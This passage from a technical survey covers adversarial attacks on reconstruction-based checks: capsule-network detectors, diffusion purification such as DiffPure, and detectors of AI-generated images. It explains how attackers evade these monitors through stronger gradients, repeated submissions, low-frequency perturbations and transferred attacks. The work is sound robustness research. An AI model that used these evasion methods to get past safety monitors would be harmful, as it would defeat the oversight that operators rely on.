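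The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and by up to 0.1 for the other two datasets. Both budgets are much larger than the common one of 8/255, or about 0.03.

Using the predicted class to reconstruct the input seems to explain only part of the capsule network's advantage. When the attacker accepted any wrong label on MNIST, the undetected rate was 87.7% for the convolutional network that used the predicted class and 70.5% for the one that did not. On the other datasets, the network that used the class did slightly better. But on CIFAR-10, a capsule network that reconstructed images from all its capsules detected attacks less well than one that used only the capsule for the predicted class.

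Attackers without the parameters did much worse. On MNIST, at most 2.4% of attacks developed on a substitute capsule network got past the real one undetected. However, each attacker trained only one substitute, and Carlini and Wagner had defeated MagNet by attacking many at once. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that keeping the parameters secret protects the check.

### Attacking the votes

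*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) re-evaluated the 2019 check with a stronger attack. In a capsule network, each lower capsule predicts what each class capsule should contain. These predictions are called votes, and a procedure called routing repeatedly reweights them by how well they agree. Gu and colleagues suspected that routing obscures the gradients an attacker follows, making the network seem more robust than it is. Their attack skips routing and manipulates the average of the votes.

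They combined it with the Reconstructive Attack and kept the 5% false positive rate. The undetected rate rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST, from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. Their check was weaker than the original even before they changed the attack, since ordinary PGD on MNIST had an undetected rate of 33.1%, whereas Qin and colleagues had reported zero. Differences in training or attack settings may explain the gap, but the original MNIST result clearly isn't robust to such details.

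### When evasion changes the picture

Some images that got past the check no longer showed their original content. Qin and colleagues displayed a random sample of house numbers that attacks had caused the networks to classify as "0" without detection. Many of those made against the capsule network actually looked like zeros, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. The capsule network's mistakes also depended on how similar the two classes look. If the network behaves as the researchers hope, an attacker should find it easier to pass off a shirt as a T-shirt than a bag as a sweater.

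They built on this in a later paper. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, call an attack *deflected* if the altered image looks to people like the class that the attacker wanted. They added capsules for the background and trained the network to give each copy the same label as its original. An image now had to pass three detectors:

- the distance between the image and its copy must stay below a threshold;
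- no other class may yield a closer copy;
- the classifier must give the copy the same label as the image.

The label comparison caught cases in which the copy was blurry or still resembled the original. In one example, the network labelled an altered 4 as a 3 but labelled its copy as a 4. The extra training was essential because, without it, this comparison alone flagged 33% of normal CIFAR-10 images.

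With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a 5% false positive rate, 28.9% of attacks designed against the whole system succeeded undetected, compared with 97.8% and 98.4% for two earlier detectors. Much of this improvement came from the classifier, which only 46.8% of the attacks fooled. Roughly six in ten of those also passed all three detectors.

To test deflection, the researchers had five online workers label each of 1,500 images of house numbers. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255. Among undetected attacks made on a substitute network, people unanimously saw the attacker's target digit in 69.7%, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. The share was lower when the attacker had the real network's parameters. On CIFAR-10, altered images did not reliably resemble the target class, but they were much harder to identify than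 the originals. Gu and colleagues likewise found that their attack on the 2019 check visibly changed some house numbers into the target digit but not others, especially large digits and those with thin strokes.

If people also see an 8, the classifier's answer is hardly a mistake, and the undetected rate overstates how often the defence failed. The same reasoning could apply to a filter for pictures of weapons, which hasn't failed if an attacker can get a picture past it only by removing the weapon.

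However, the argument works best for narrow classes such as digits. A monitor's "harmless" class may include holiday photographs, recipes and most computer code. A decoder that can reconstruct all of these could probably reconstruct many harmful inputs too, so an attacker would not have to change much. A more specific prediction, such as a caption, would constrain the reconstruction more. Forcing an attacker to change how an input looks to people is also not enough if the input still has its harmful effect on an AI system. Deflection also does not protect against an attacker who wants false alarms, because any input that triggers the check would serve that purpose.

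### Other designs that use the classifier

*MixDefense* (2021) presents a related check called ContraNet, in which a generative model rebuilds the input image from the image itself and the predicted label. A trained network then judges how similar the rebuilt image is to the input, rather than relying on pixel distance. *MixDefense* notes that a smaller perturbation makes the contradiction between image and label more evident, because more of the original content remains. With ordinary reconstruction checks, a smaller perturbation is harder to detect. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See in Not What the Network Infers*, report that images designed to bypass ContraNet come to resemble the target class, as with the capsule networks.

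*Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses the gap in training. Its decoder receives the classifier's scores for the labels and a separate code for the rest of the image's content. During training, the decoder also receives mismatched pairs, made by moving the highest score to a wrong label, and is penalised if the copies it makes from them are too close to the original. This imitates an attack without using attacked images. The method raised the AUROC for detecting PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.769 to 0.942. In a small test on text, where the decoder rebuilt sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), the AUROC for detecting attacks that swap in synonyms was between 0.78 and 0.89.

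Zhang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and detector together and found a trade-off. When the attack put more weight on avoiding detection, it fooled the classifier less often, and when it put more weight on fooling the classifier, the detector flagged it. But their plots follow the attack for only about 20 steps, compared with 200 to 1,000 in the Reconstructive Attack. They also used a single combined loss, the version Qin and colleagues had found weaker. A longer and better-designed attack might be considerably more effective.

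In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) rebuild the image from the classifier's internal features without selecting those for the predicted class. Like MagNet, the system rejects an image if its copy is poor and otherwise classifies the copy. On MNIST, the check detected every image from the fast gradient sign method, with a false positive rate of 0.16%. On CIFAR-10, it detected every such image at most of the attack strengths tested, with a false positive rate of 3.49%. The main tests assumed an attacker who didn't know about the defence. The results probably wouldn't hold against one who did, because the design resembles the convolutional network that rebuilt images from its whole last hidden layer. That network had undetected rates of at least 70% under the Reconstructive Attack.

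### Generative classifiers

A *generative classifier* goes further and uses the fit between the image and each class to choose the label. It learns a model p(x|y) of what images of each class y look like and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)

When all classes are equally common, a generative classifier picks the class under which the image is most probable. A diffusion model can do this by trying each label and choosing the one with which it removes added noise most accurately, so an attacker has no separate classifier to fool. The 2020 system's rule that no other class may yield a closer copy works much like checking the prediction with a generative classifier.

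Comparing classes also avoids some of the problems with density models. Le Lan and Dinh's re-encodings change an image's density by the same factor under every class, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. But a generative classifier always assigns a label, even to an image that fits every class badly. To reject such an image, it would need a threshold on the fit itself, which would bring back the problems that comparing classes avoids.

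Recent work suggests that the approach has advantages. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers are more accurate than standard ones, both on familiar data and when the data changes in realistic ways. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) states that earlier diffusion-based classifiers are robust to attacks and make mistakes similar to people's.

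The compute that generative classifiers need is a serious obstacle for a monitor that has to read everything. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* says that running them, especially diffusion-based ones, currently takes too much compute to be practical. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tries to reduce the compute by using VAR, a type of model that generates images from coarse to fine. Other papers use diffusion models only to build a better ordinary classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses their features and synthetic images during training, so classifying an input later takes no extra compute. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on a diffusion model's features. These classifiers gain some robustness with little compute, but they are less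 accurate, with and without attacks, than the best networks trained on attacked images.

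## Diffusion purification: how measured robustness fell as tests improved

A diffusion model can also protect an existing classifier without replacing or retraining it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding noise to every incoming image, removing the noise with a diffusion model, and giving the classifier the result. This method, DiffPure, does the same job as MagNet's reformer but with a much stronger generative model. Other researchers have since tested it many times, and its measured robustness has fallen considerably.

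### Noise and denoising

DiffPure first turns the incoming image x′ into

x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the amount of noise rises. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used the first 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps, which makes α about 0.9. If colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 0.06. The noise therefore swamps the manipulation. The diffusion model then removes it in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise as it goes, so two runs on the same image give different copies.

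Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of normal ones, but too little or too much noise reduces accuracy on attacked images. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, report that DiffPure's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rises from 40.6% to 48.2% as the noise setting increases from 0.2 to 0.3, then falls to 41.7% at 0.4. On normal images, accuracy falls from 74.0% at 0.2 to 61.7% at 0.4.

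Purification alone does not flag manipulated inputs. The operator can turn it into a detector by running the monitor on both the original and the purified copy and flagging the input when the verdicts differ, as MagNet's divergence detectors do. An attacker then has to get the same wrong verdict on both versions, whereas fooling plain purification takes only a wrong verdict on the copy. However, every normal input whose verdict changes after purification becomes a false alarm.

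### From 71% to 46%

Researchers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after an attack alters them. Nie and colleagues measured it on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Later papers quote either figure as the original result, and both are correct.

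*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a different attack with the same dataset, budget and number of images. Robust accuracy fell to 46.84% with the smaller classifier and 51.13% with the larger one. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured 45.83%.

Li and colleagues present their result as a drop from 71.29% and 51.13%, which are the figures for the larger classifier. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, set it beside the 46.84% for the smaller one and call the two comparable. The first drop is at least 20 points with either classifier. The second is between one and five points, depending on which comparison is right, and a test on 512 images has a standard error of about two points. So nearly all of the well-established decline came from Lee and Kim's evaluation. (Pei and colleagues list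 56.84% for DiffPure with the smaller classifier. This is probably a misprint for 46.84%, since their neighbouring figures match Lee and Kim's.)

DiffPure had originally beaten *adversarial training*, in which developers train the classifier itself on attacked images, but Lee and Kim's tests reversed that ranking. Adversarially trained classifiers of the smaller type kept about 65% accuracy under the same kind of attack that reduced DiffPure to 47%. Nie and colleagues had also found that combining the two defences helped, but Lee and Kim found that purifying images before they reached one adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69% to 58%.

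### Gradients through a hundred random steps

Nie and colleagues tried to attack the whole system, including the purifier. The difficulty was computing the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the final label. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: memory use, gradients that vanish or explode, and randomness.

The memory problem arises because the standard way to compute a gradient stores the intermediate results of every operation. Each denoising step runs a large neural network, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes. Gradients can vanish or explode because the computation multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% would remain.

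Researchers have used several ways around the memory limit:

- *BPDA* runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. DiffPure's robust accuracy against this attack was 81.40%, because the purifier actually changes images a great deal.
- The *adjoint method*, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but numerical errors can spoil it.
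- A *surrogate process* removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the gradient fits into memory. This was Lee and Kim's approach.
- *Checkpointing* stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives the exact gradient but takes longer. Li and colleagues used it, as did *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024).

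Randomness causes a different problem. The defender will purify the image with noise that the attacker can't predict, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The usual remedy is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which averages the gradient over K draws:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ ℓ(c(f(x′, ωₖ)), y)

Here f(x′, ωₖ) is the copy the purifier makes with the k-th draw of noise, c is the classifier, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. Li and colleagues used 20 draws at each of 200 attack steps. With 100 denoising steps per copy, that comes to 400,000 runs of the diffusion model's network for a single image, not counting the gradient computations. Most tests use only 512 images because of this amount of computation.

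Lee and Kim's results show how much measured robustness depends on the choice of method. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy with the smaller classifier. The AutoAttack result with adjoint gradients comes from Nie and colleagues.

| Gradient method | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Changing only the attack made DiffPure look slightly stronger, and changing only the gradients lowered its accuracy by seven points. Changing both lowered it by 24 points. A tester who tried one improvement at a time could easily have concluded that the original result was sound.

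Li and colleagues found that doubling the number of draws or attack steps changed their result by less than half a point. This suggests that this attack had reached its limit, but a different attack could still do better. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all draws can mislead an attacker, because if different draws require conflicting changes, the average change may work against none of them.

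### Repeated attempts and smoother changes

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier program for computing these gradients by checkpointing. In one case, rounding made the forward and backward computations run the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels. After they fixed the errors, AutoAttack did much better than in earlier work, so Lee and Kim's advice to prefer PGD may have depended partly on the quality of the gradients.

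Kassis and colleagues also object to judging an attack by a single purified copy. An altered image that fools the system in 20% of random draws will usually fail a single test, but an attacker can submit it again. When they counted an attack as successful if any of several purified copies fooled the classifier, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. *DiffHammer* had introduced this measure, typically with ten copies, on the assumption that the system would block the attacker after that many attempts. Kassis and colleagues reply that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers can retry as often as they like.

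If a defender computed the noise from the image itself, resubmitting the same file would always give the same result. But an attacker could still get a new draw of the noise by changing one pixel by one step.

Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying several copies of an image and taking the most common label. This restored some robustness against attacks with a fixed budget per pixel. They then reduced robust accuracy to about 0% with *low-frequency* changes, which vary gradually across the image, such as a slight brightening of a whole region. Purifiers are good at removing speckle that differs from pixel to pixel, but a gradual change looks like a natural property of the picture. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under this attack on CIFAR-10, although its own purifier was more robust.

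The 0% result isn't directly comparable with 45.83%, because the low-frequency attack limits the change in the image on a perceptual measure, not the change to each pixel. The attack is still a fair test of the defence, since an attacker targeting a real monitor wouldn't have to respect a per-pixel limit either, but part of the attack's success may come from larger changes. Newer purifiers could be even more exposed to it. Pei and colleagues' method copies much of the low-frequency content directly from the input, because they observed that ordinary attacks do most of their damage at high frequencies. They report 59.39% and 62.50% under PGD with the two classifiers, but an attacker who put the manipulation into the low frequencies would probably do much better. They acknowledge that accurate gradients are still difficult to compute quickly, for their method as well as earlier ones.

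### What the remaining robustness comes from

An unprotected classifier has a robust accuracy near zero under these attacks, while DiffPure kept 46% in the standard test. Liu and Wei attribute that 46% partly to randomness and partly to compression.

To separate the two, Liu and Wei fixed the noise so that the attacker knew which draw the defender would use. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a BPDA attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They regard the remaining accuracy as genuine robustness and attribute the lost accuracy to the attacker's earlier inability to find the best direction. Attacks optimised for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack to 0.17.

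Their estimate of the share due to randomness is probably too high for DiffPure as now tested. With averaging, their attack still left 59.3% robust accuracy, well above the 45.83% that Li and colleagues measured. If the lower figure is right, knowing the noise removes roughly half of the remaining robustness, not two thirds. Randomness still offers some protection against an attacker with a single attempt, who can't know which noise the defender will draw, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one favourable draw.

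Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy was 70.64% when their defence added fresh noise during denoising, but 39.86% when the process was deterministic. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. Li and colleagues made much the same comparison with their better attack and found 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% with deterministic denoising, so most of the apparent benefit of randomness had come from weak testing.

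Compression accounts for the part that survives when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and Wei measured how much a purifier shrinks a small perturbation η:

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

with the same noise in both runs. A rate of 0.25 means that two images end up four times closer together after purification. A shorter perturbation is less likely to carry an image across the boundary between two labels. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for different amounts of noise.

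| Noise steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The compression rate was measured with random perturbations, most of which point away from the data manifold. Changes along the manifold largely survive purification, as they do with the flat-subspace autoencoder.

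Robustness may also come from how realistic the copies look. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image compression models, which encode a picture into a small file and decode it again. Some versions only reproduce the original as closely as they can, while others also add plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where the file has lost it. These models don't use random noise, so randomness can't explain the results. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, raising the realism of a model called CRDR increased robust accuracy from 8.60% to 21.18%, and a second model improved from 12.20% to 21.10%. The added detail may help by covering up the manipulation, and realistic copies also resemble the pictures the classifier was trained on.

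The advantage was limited at 16/255, where CRDR's accuracy was 7.98% with high realism and 4.10% without. Attacks in this study ran for ten steps by default, compared with 200 in the tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so stronger attacks might narrow the gap. Räber and colleagues checked for misleading gradients, partly by training a separate network to imitate the compression model and attacking through that, and concluded that they weren't the cause. They didn't test diffusion models because of the computation required, so whether realism explains any of DiffPure's robustness is still unknown.

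### Using the purified copy to detect tampering

Liu and Wei found that purification, despite its name, moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals. The average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. Nie and colleagues' theory had allowed for this, since their upper limit on the distance between the purified and the original image is never smaller than the attacker's change and grows with the noise.

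Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They added small random changes to images and recorded how each pixel of the purified copy responded. Few pixels returned to their original values, and many shifted in a consistent direction whichever way the input had changed. Purifiers thus seem to work mainly by smoothing and redirecting a manipulation, and rarely restore the clean input.

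This is a problem for a check that measures the pixel distance between an image and its diffusion copy. In Liu and Wei's experiments, copies of the same clean image lay about 3.28 from their common centre, with a spread of about 0.45, so a normal image's reconstruction error is probably at least 3.28. If the purifier also removed a perturbation of length 1.08 unrelated to that error, the total would rise to about √(3.28² + 1.08²) ≈ 3.45, a 5% increase that would be hard to notice among normal variations. Adding less noise would make the copies more faithful but would also remove less of the manipulation.

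Comparing the monitor's verdicts should work better, because it ignores changes that don't affect the label. Wang and colleagues studied purification, not detection, but their results allow a rough estimate. They used 500 ImageNet-style pictures that an unprotected classifier labelled correctly. After DiffPure, the classifier still labelled 95.2% correctly, so a check that flags every change of label would have a false positive rate of 4.8%. An ordinary attack with a budget of 4/255 fooled the unprotected classifier every time but succeeded on only 6% of the purified copies. The check would therefore have caught at least 94% of these attacks, a good detection rate against an oblivious attacker.

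The check would have done much worse against an attacker who expected purification. Wang and colleagues optimised images against a simplified purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on DiffPure. They knew the classifier but had no access to DiffPure. The images fooled the unprotected classifier 87.6% of the time and the classifier behind DiffPure 63.6% of the time, so at least 51% fooled both. Some of these may have received two different wrong labels, which would trigger an alarm, but the attacker hadn't tried to make the labels match. A monitor that chooses only between "harmful" and "harmless" has one wrong verdict for each input, so any attack that fools it both times would pass the check.

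The same images also worked against seven other purifiers, with success rates from 58.0% to 96.2%. Keeping the choice of purifier secret would therefore offer limited protection. Wang and colleagues don't expect detectors in general to share weaknesses in this way, but a detector that compares verdicts contains a purifier and probably has the purifier's weaknesses.

The false positive rate of 4.8% would also be far too high for a monitor that blocks inputs. Voting over several purified copies might reduce it. Lee and Kim found that combining 40 copies raised accuracy on normal images by eight points at a high noise level, without changing robust accuracy. But this multiplies the computation required, and Nie and colleagues already considered the method too slow for real-time use. A faster denoiser could offset some of the extra computation. In Li and colleagues' tests, a deterministic process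 with a single denoising step was about as robust as one with 100.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to steer the diffusion model towards the input, so that normal images change less. Lee and Kim tested this on a related purifier. Steering by visual similarity raised accuracy on normal images from 87.7% to 93.8%, but it lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. Tests with the BPDA attack barely showed this drop, with robust accuracy of 75.2% without steering and 74.0% with it. A purifier that copies normal images more faithfully also tends to copy the manipulation, so an operator who tunes it for fewer false alarms may make it easier to evade.

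## AI-generated image detectors that rely on reconstruction error

Some detectors of AI-generated images also compare a picture with its reconstruction, but they treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that AI made the picture, whereas a check that protects a monitor treats a large error as a sign of tampering. Two studies from 2026 attacked such detectors, and their results help show how easily an attacker can raise or lower reconstruction error.

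### Why a generator rebuilds its own images best

A *latent diffusion model*, such as Stable Diffusion, removes noise from a short code instead of from pixels. The decoder d of its autoencoder then turns the denoised code z into a picture, so every picture the model makes has the form d(z). If the encoder e recovers roughly the same code from the picture, the decoder returns roughly the same picture, and the reconstruction error is close to zero.

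A photograph usually has no code that reproduces it exactly. Its error is at least its distance to the nearest picture that the decoder can produce:

‖x − d(e(x))‖ ≥ min_z ‖x − d(z)‖

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values but a code of only 4,096 numbers, so the decoder cannot produce most possible pictures. Bouman and Heskes considered it a fault that an autoencoder can perfectly copy pictures decoded from arbitrary codes, but these detectors use the same property to identify generated images.

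If the explanation is right, the autoencoder used to generate a picture should also reconstruct it best. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) tested this with 1,000 photographs and 1,000 pictures from each generator. The table gives the *average precision*, the mean precision across different detection rates. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Pictures from | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder |
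|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.992 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 |

Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but the results suggest that it resembles the one in Stable Diffusion 2.

### Five detectors

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, used a diffusion model that works on pixels. Their method, DIRE, runs a deterministic denoising process backwards to turn a picture x into noise I(x), then runs it forwards to turn the noise into a copy R(I(x)). It records the difference at every pixel:

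DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

A classifier trained on the differences between images and their reconstructions decides whether a picture is real or generated. Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99.9% on bedroom pictures from eight diffusion models.

However, the classifiers had apparently learned to recognise a file format. Ricker and colleagues found that the released difference images were JPEG files for photographs and PNG files for generated pictures. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that PNG compression does not. When they converted the PNG files to JPEG, the released classifiers' accuracy fell from at least 99.6% to about 50%. They also took 1,000 difference images from generated pictures and converted half to JPEG. The classifiers labelled at least 99.4% of that half as real.

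Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE²*, replaced DIRE's long round trip with a single denoising step. LaRE² encodes the picture into a code x₀, adds random noise ε, and measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise:

LaRE(x) = average over ε of (ε − ε_θ(√α · x₀ + √(1 − α) · ε))²

Here ε_θ is the model's prediction and α sets the amount of noise. Squaring each number separately gives a map of the parts of the picture that the model handles badly. Making this map takes an eighth of the time that DIRE needs. A classifier then uses the map together with the picture. Classifiers trained on one generator and tested on eight had a mean accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 67.2% for DIRE. But the error map was not the main source of this accuracy. When the training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 66.2% with the map alone, 73.1% with the picture alone, and 84.5% with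 the full combination.

AEROBLADE needs neither a denoising process nor a trained classifier. It passes the picture through the autoencoder ae and computes

Δ(x) = LPIPS(x, ae(x))

where LPIPS is a distance between the features that an image classifier computes for two pictures. If several autoencoders are available, AEROBLADE uses the smallest error. With a false positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of the pictures from each of seven generators. The choice of distance was important. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the average precision was 0.959 with standard LPIPS but only 0.534 with the mean squared pixel error.

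AEROBLADE has trouble with simple pictures, since autoencoders copy plain areas well whoever made them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HFI*, therefore subtract the error of a slightly blurred version b(x):

HFI(x) = LPIPS(x, ae(x)) − LPIPS(b(x), ae(b(x)))

Blurring barely changes a plain background, so the background's contribution largely cancels and the score depends mostly on fine detail. With the Stable Diffusion 1.4 autoencoder, this raised mean AUROC from 0.928 to 0.959 on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators.

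RDD, which Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*, introduced, extends HFI. Its image score is

S_image(x) = HFI(x) − ½ HFI(x turned by 90 degrees)

Rotating a generated picture raises the autoencoder's reconstruction error more than rotating a photograph does, so the subtraction lowers the scores of generated pictures more. RDD multiplies the result by the square of a *latent score*, which measures how well a diffusion model removes noise from the picture's code. The full method reached a mean AUROC of 0.981 on GenImage. On bedroom pictures, most of them from generators without a comparable autoencoder, it reached 0.940, while AEROBLADE scored 0.476, no better than chance.

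### Large changes without an attacker

Even without an attacker, these scores depend heavily on technical details. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) rebuilt AEROBLADE and tested it on 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage. Changing the network that computes LPIPS raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. With the better network, resizing the pictures instead of cropping them at their original resolution raised the AUROC from 0.528 to 0.911 for the generator BigGAN, but lowered it from 0.989 to 0.834 for Midjourney.

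Their results also support the theory only partly. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 should have been the easiest to detect, because their autoencoder belongs to the same family as the one in the test. Yet their AUROC was 0.840 at best, well below the 0.983 for the generator GLIDE. When Choi and colleagues evaluated RDD, they measured 0.978 for AEROBLADE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures from the same benchmark, so differences in implementation probably explain much of the gap. Resizing or compressing a picture also means it no longer exactly matches the decoder's output, which weakens the reason to expect a small error.

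*Revisiting Reconstruction-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that simple structures and regular textures cause both missed detections and false alarms. *RED* (2026) combines reconstructions at several levels of detail with features of the original image, and reports that this combination is robust to common image degradations.

### Twelve detectors under attack

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three detection methods, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. They prepared a version of each for four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM), which gave them 12 detectors. The AEROBLADE versions needed only a threshold, not a trained classifier. They tested each detector on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated pictures.

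The attacker knew everything about the detector and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The attack took 100 gradient steps, using the adjoint method to compute gradients through DIRE's long reconstruction. All 12 detectors were reliable on unaltered pictures, but their accuracy fell to almost zero under attack. The adjoint method's numerical errors had made diffusion purification look stronger than it was, but they are less of a concern here because the attack succeeded despite them.

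An accuracy near zero on a balanced test means that the attack made almost all generated pictures pass as photographs and almost all photographs pass as generated. AEROBLADE was still about 20% accurate when the attack budget was only 1/255, while DIRE's accuracy collapsed as soon as the attack began. If the JPEG problem also affected the new versions of DIRE, they might be fragile partly because they depend on faint compression traces.

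The researchers then made altered pictures for one detector and tested them on detectors that used a different method and, in most cases, a different generator. The table gives the detectors' remaining average accuracy.

| Attack developed on | Tested on DIRE | Tested on LaRE² | Tested on AEROBLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | – | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| LaRE² | 52.0% | – | 50.0% |
| AEROBLADE | 49.3% | 49.9% | – |

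Like the attack on MagNet with copied autoencoders, these attacks transferred without access to the target's parameters. Jiang and colleagues report that the detectors gave every picture the same label, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that half of the attacks in each direction succeeded. A detector that labels every picture "real" misses all the generated ones, while a detector that labels every picture "generated" catches them all but also flags every photograph.

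In a test of which label detectors fall back on when given pure noise, AEROBLADE labelled every image real, whichever generator it was prepared for, while DIRE labelled every image generated when it was trained on ADM. An attacker who wants to hide a generated picture can therefore probably rely on transfer against AEROBLADE, but not against every version of DIRE.

### A weak signal and two failed defences

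A reconstruction error is a small difference between two similar pictures, so even a faint perturbation can swamp it. Jiang and colleagues call this a low *signal-to-noise ratio*. They measured the relative change in the detector's features φ between the original picture x and the attacked picture x′:

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the features by nearly their original size. The values for LaRE² were lower. Large feature changes could plausibly explain the failure, but ρ also measures the strength of a successful attack, so a high value doesn't prove what caused it.

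The researchers expected adversarial training to work better when ρ is low. Their results for 8/255 are consistent with this.

| Generator | DIRE, unaltered | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², unaltered | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

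LaRE² did very well on FLUX, but in the other three cases, labelling every picture "real" would have given better results under attack. LaRE²'s classifier also receives the picture itself, so its success on FLUX may not come from the reconstruction error. The experiment probably understates what adversarial training could achieve. To save computation, the researchers trained DIRE on perturbed difference images instead of perturbed pictures, and they didn't compute gradients through LaRE²'s error map during training.

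Diffusion purification left accuracy near 50% in most settings. It also reduced accuracy on images that had not been attacked, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. This is expected, because the purifier turns every photograph into the output of a diffusion model, which removes the difference the detectors rely on.

### Attacks that use only the autoencoder

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) studied the detectors AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. Two of the three researchers had helped develop AEROBLADE. The team used 100 photographs and 300 images generated by Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and perturbed only the generated images.

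Their attacks don't use the detector at all. One looks for a perturbation η that moves the picture's code as far as possible, and the other directly increases the distance between the picture and its copy:

L_latent = ‖e(x) − e(x + η)‖

L_pixel = LPIPS(x + η, ae(x + η))

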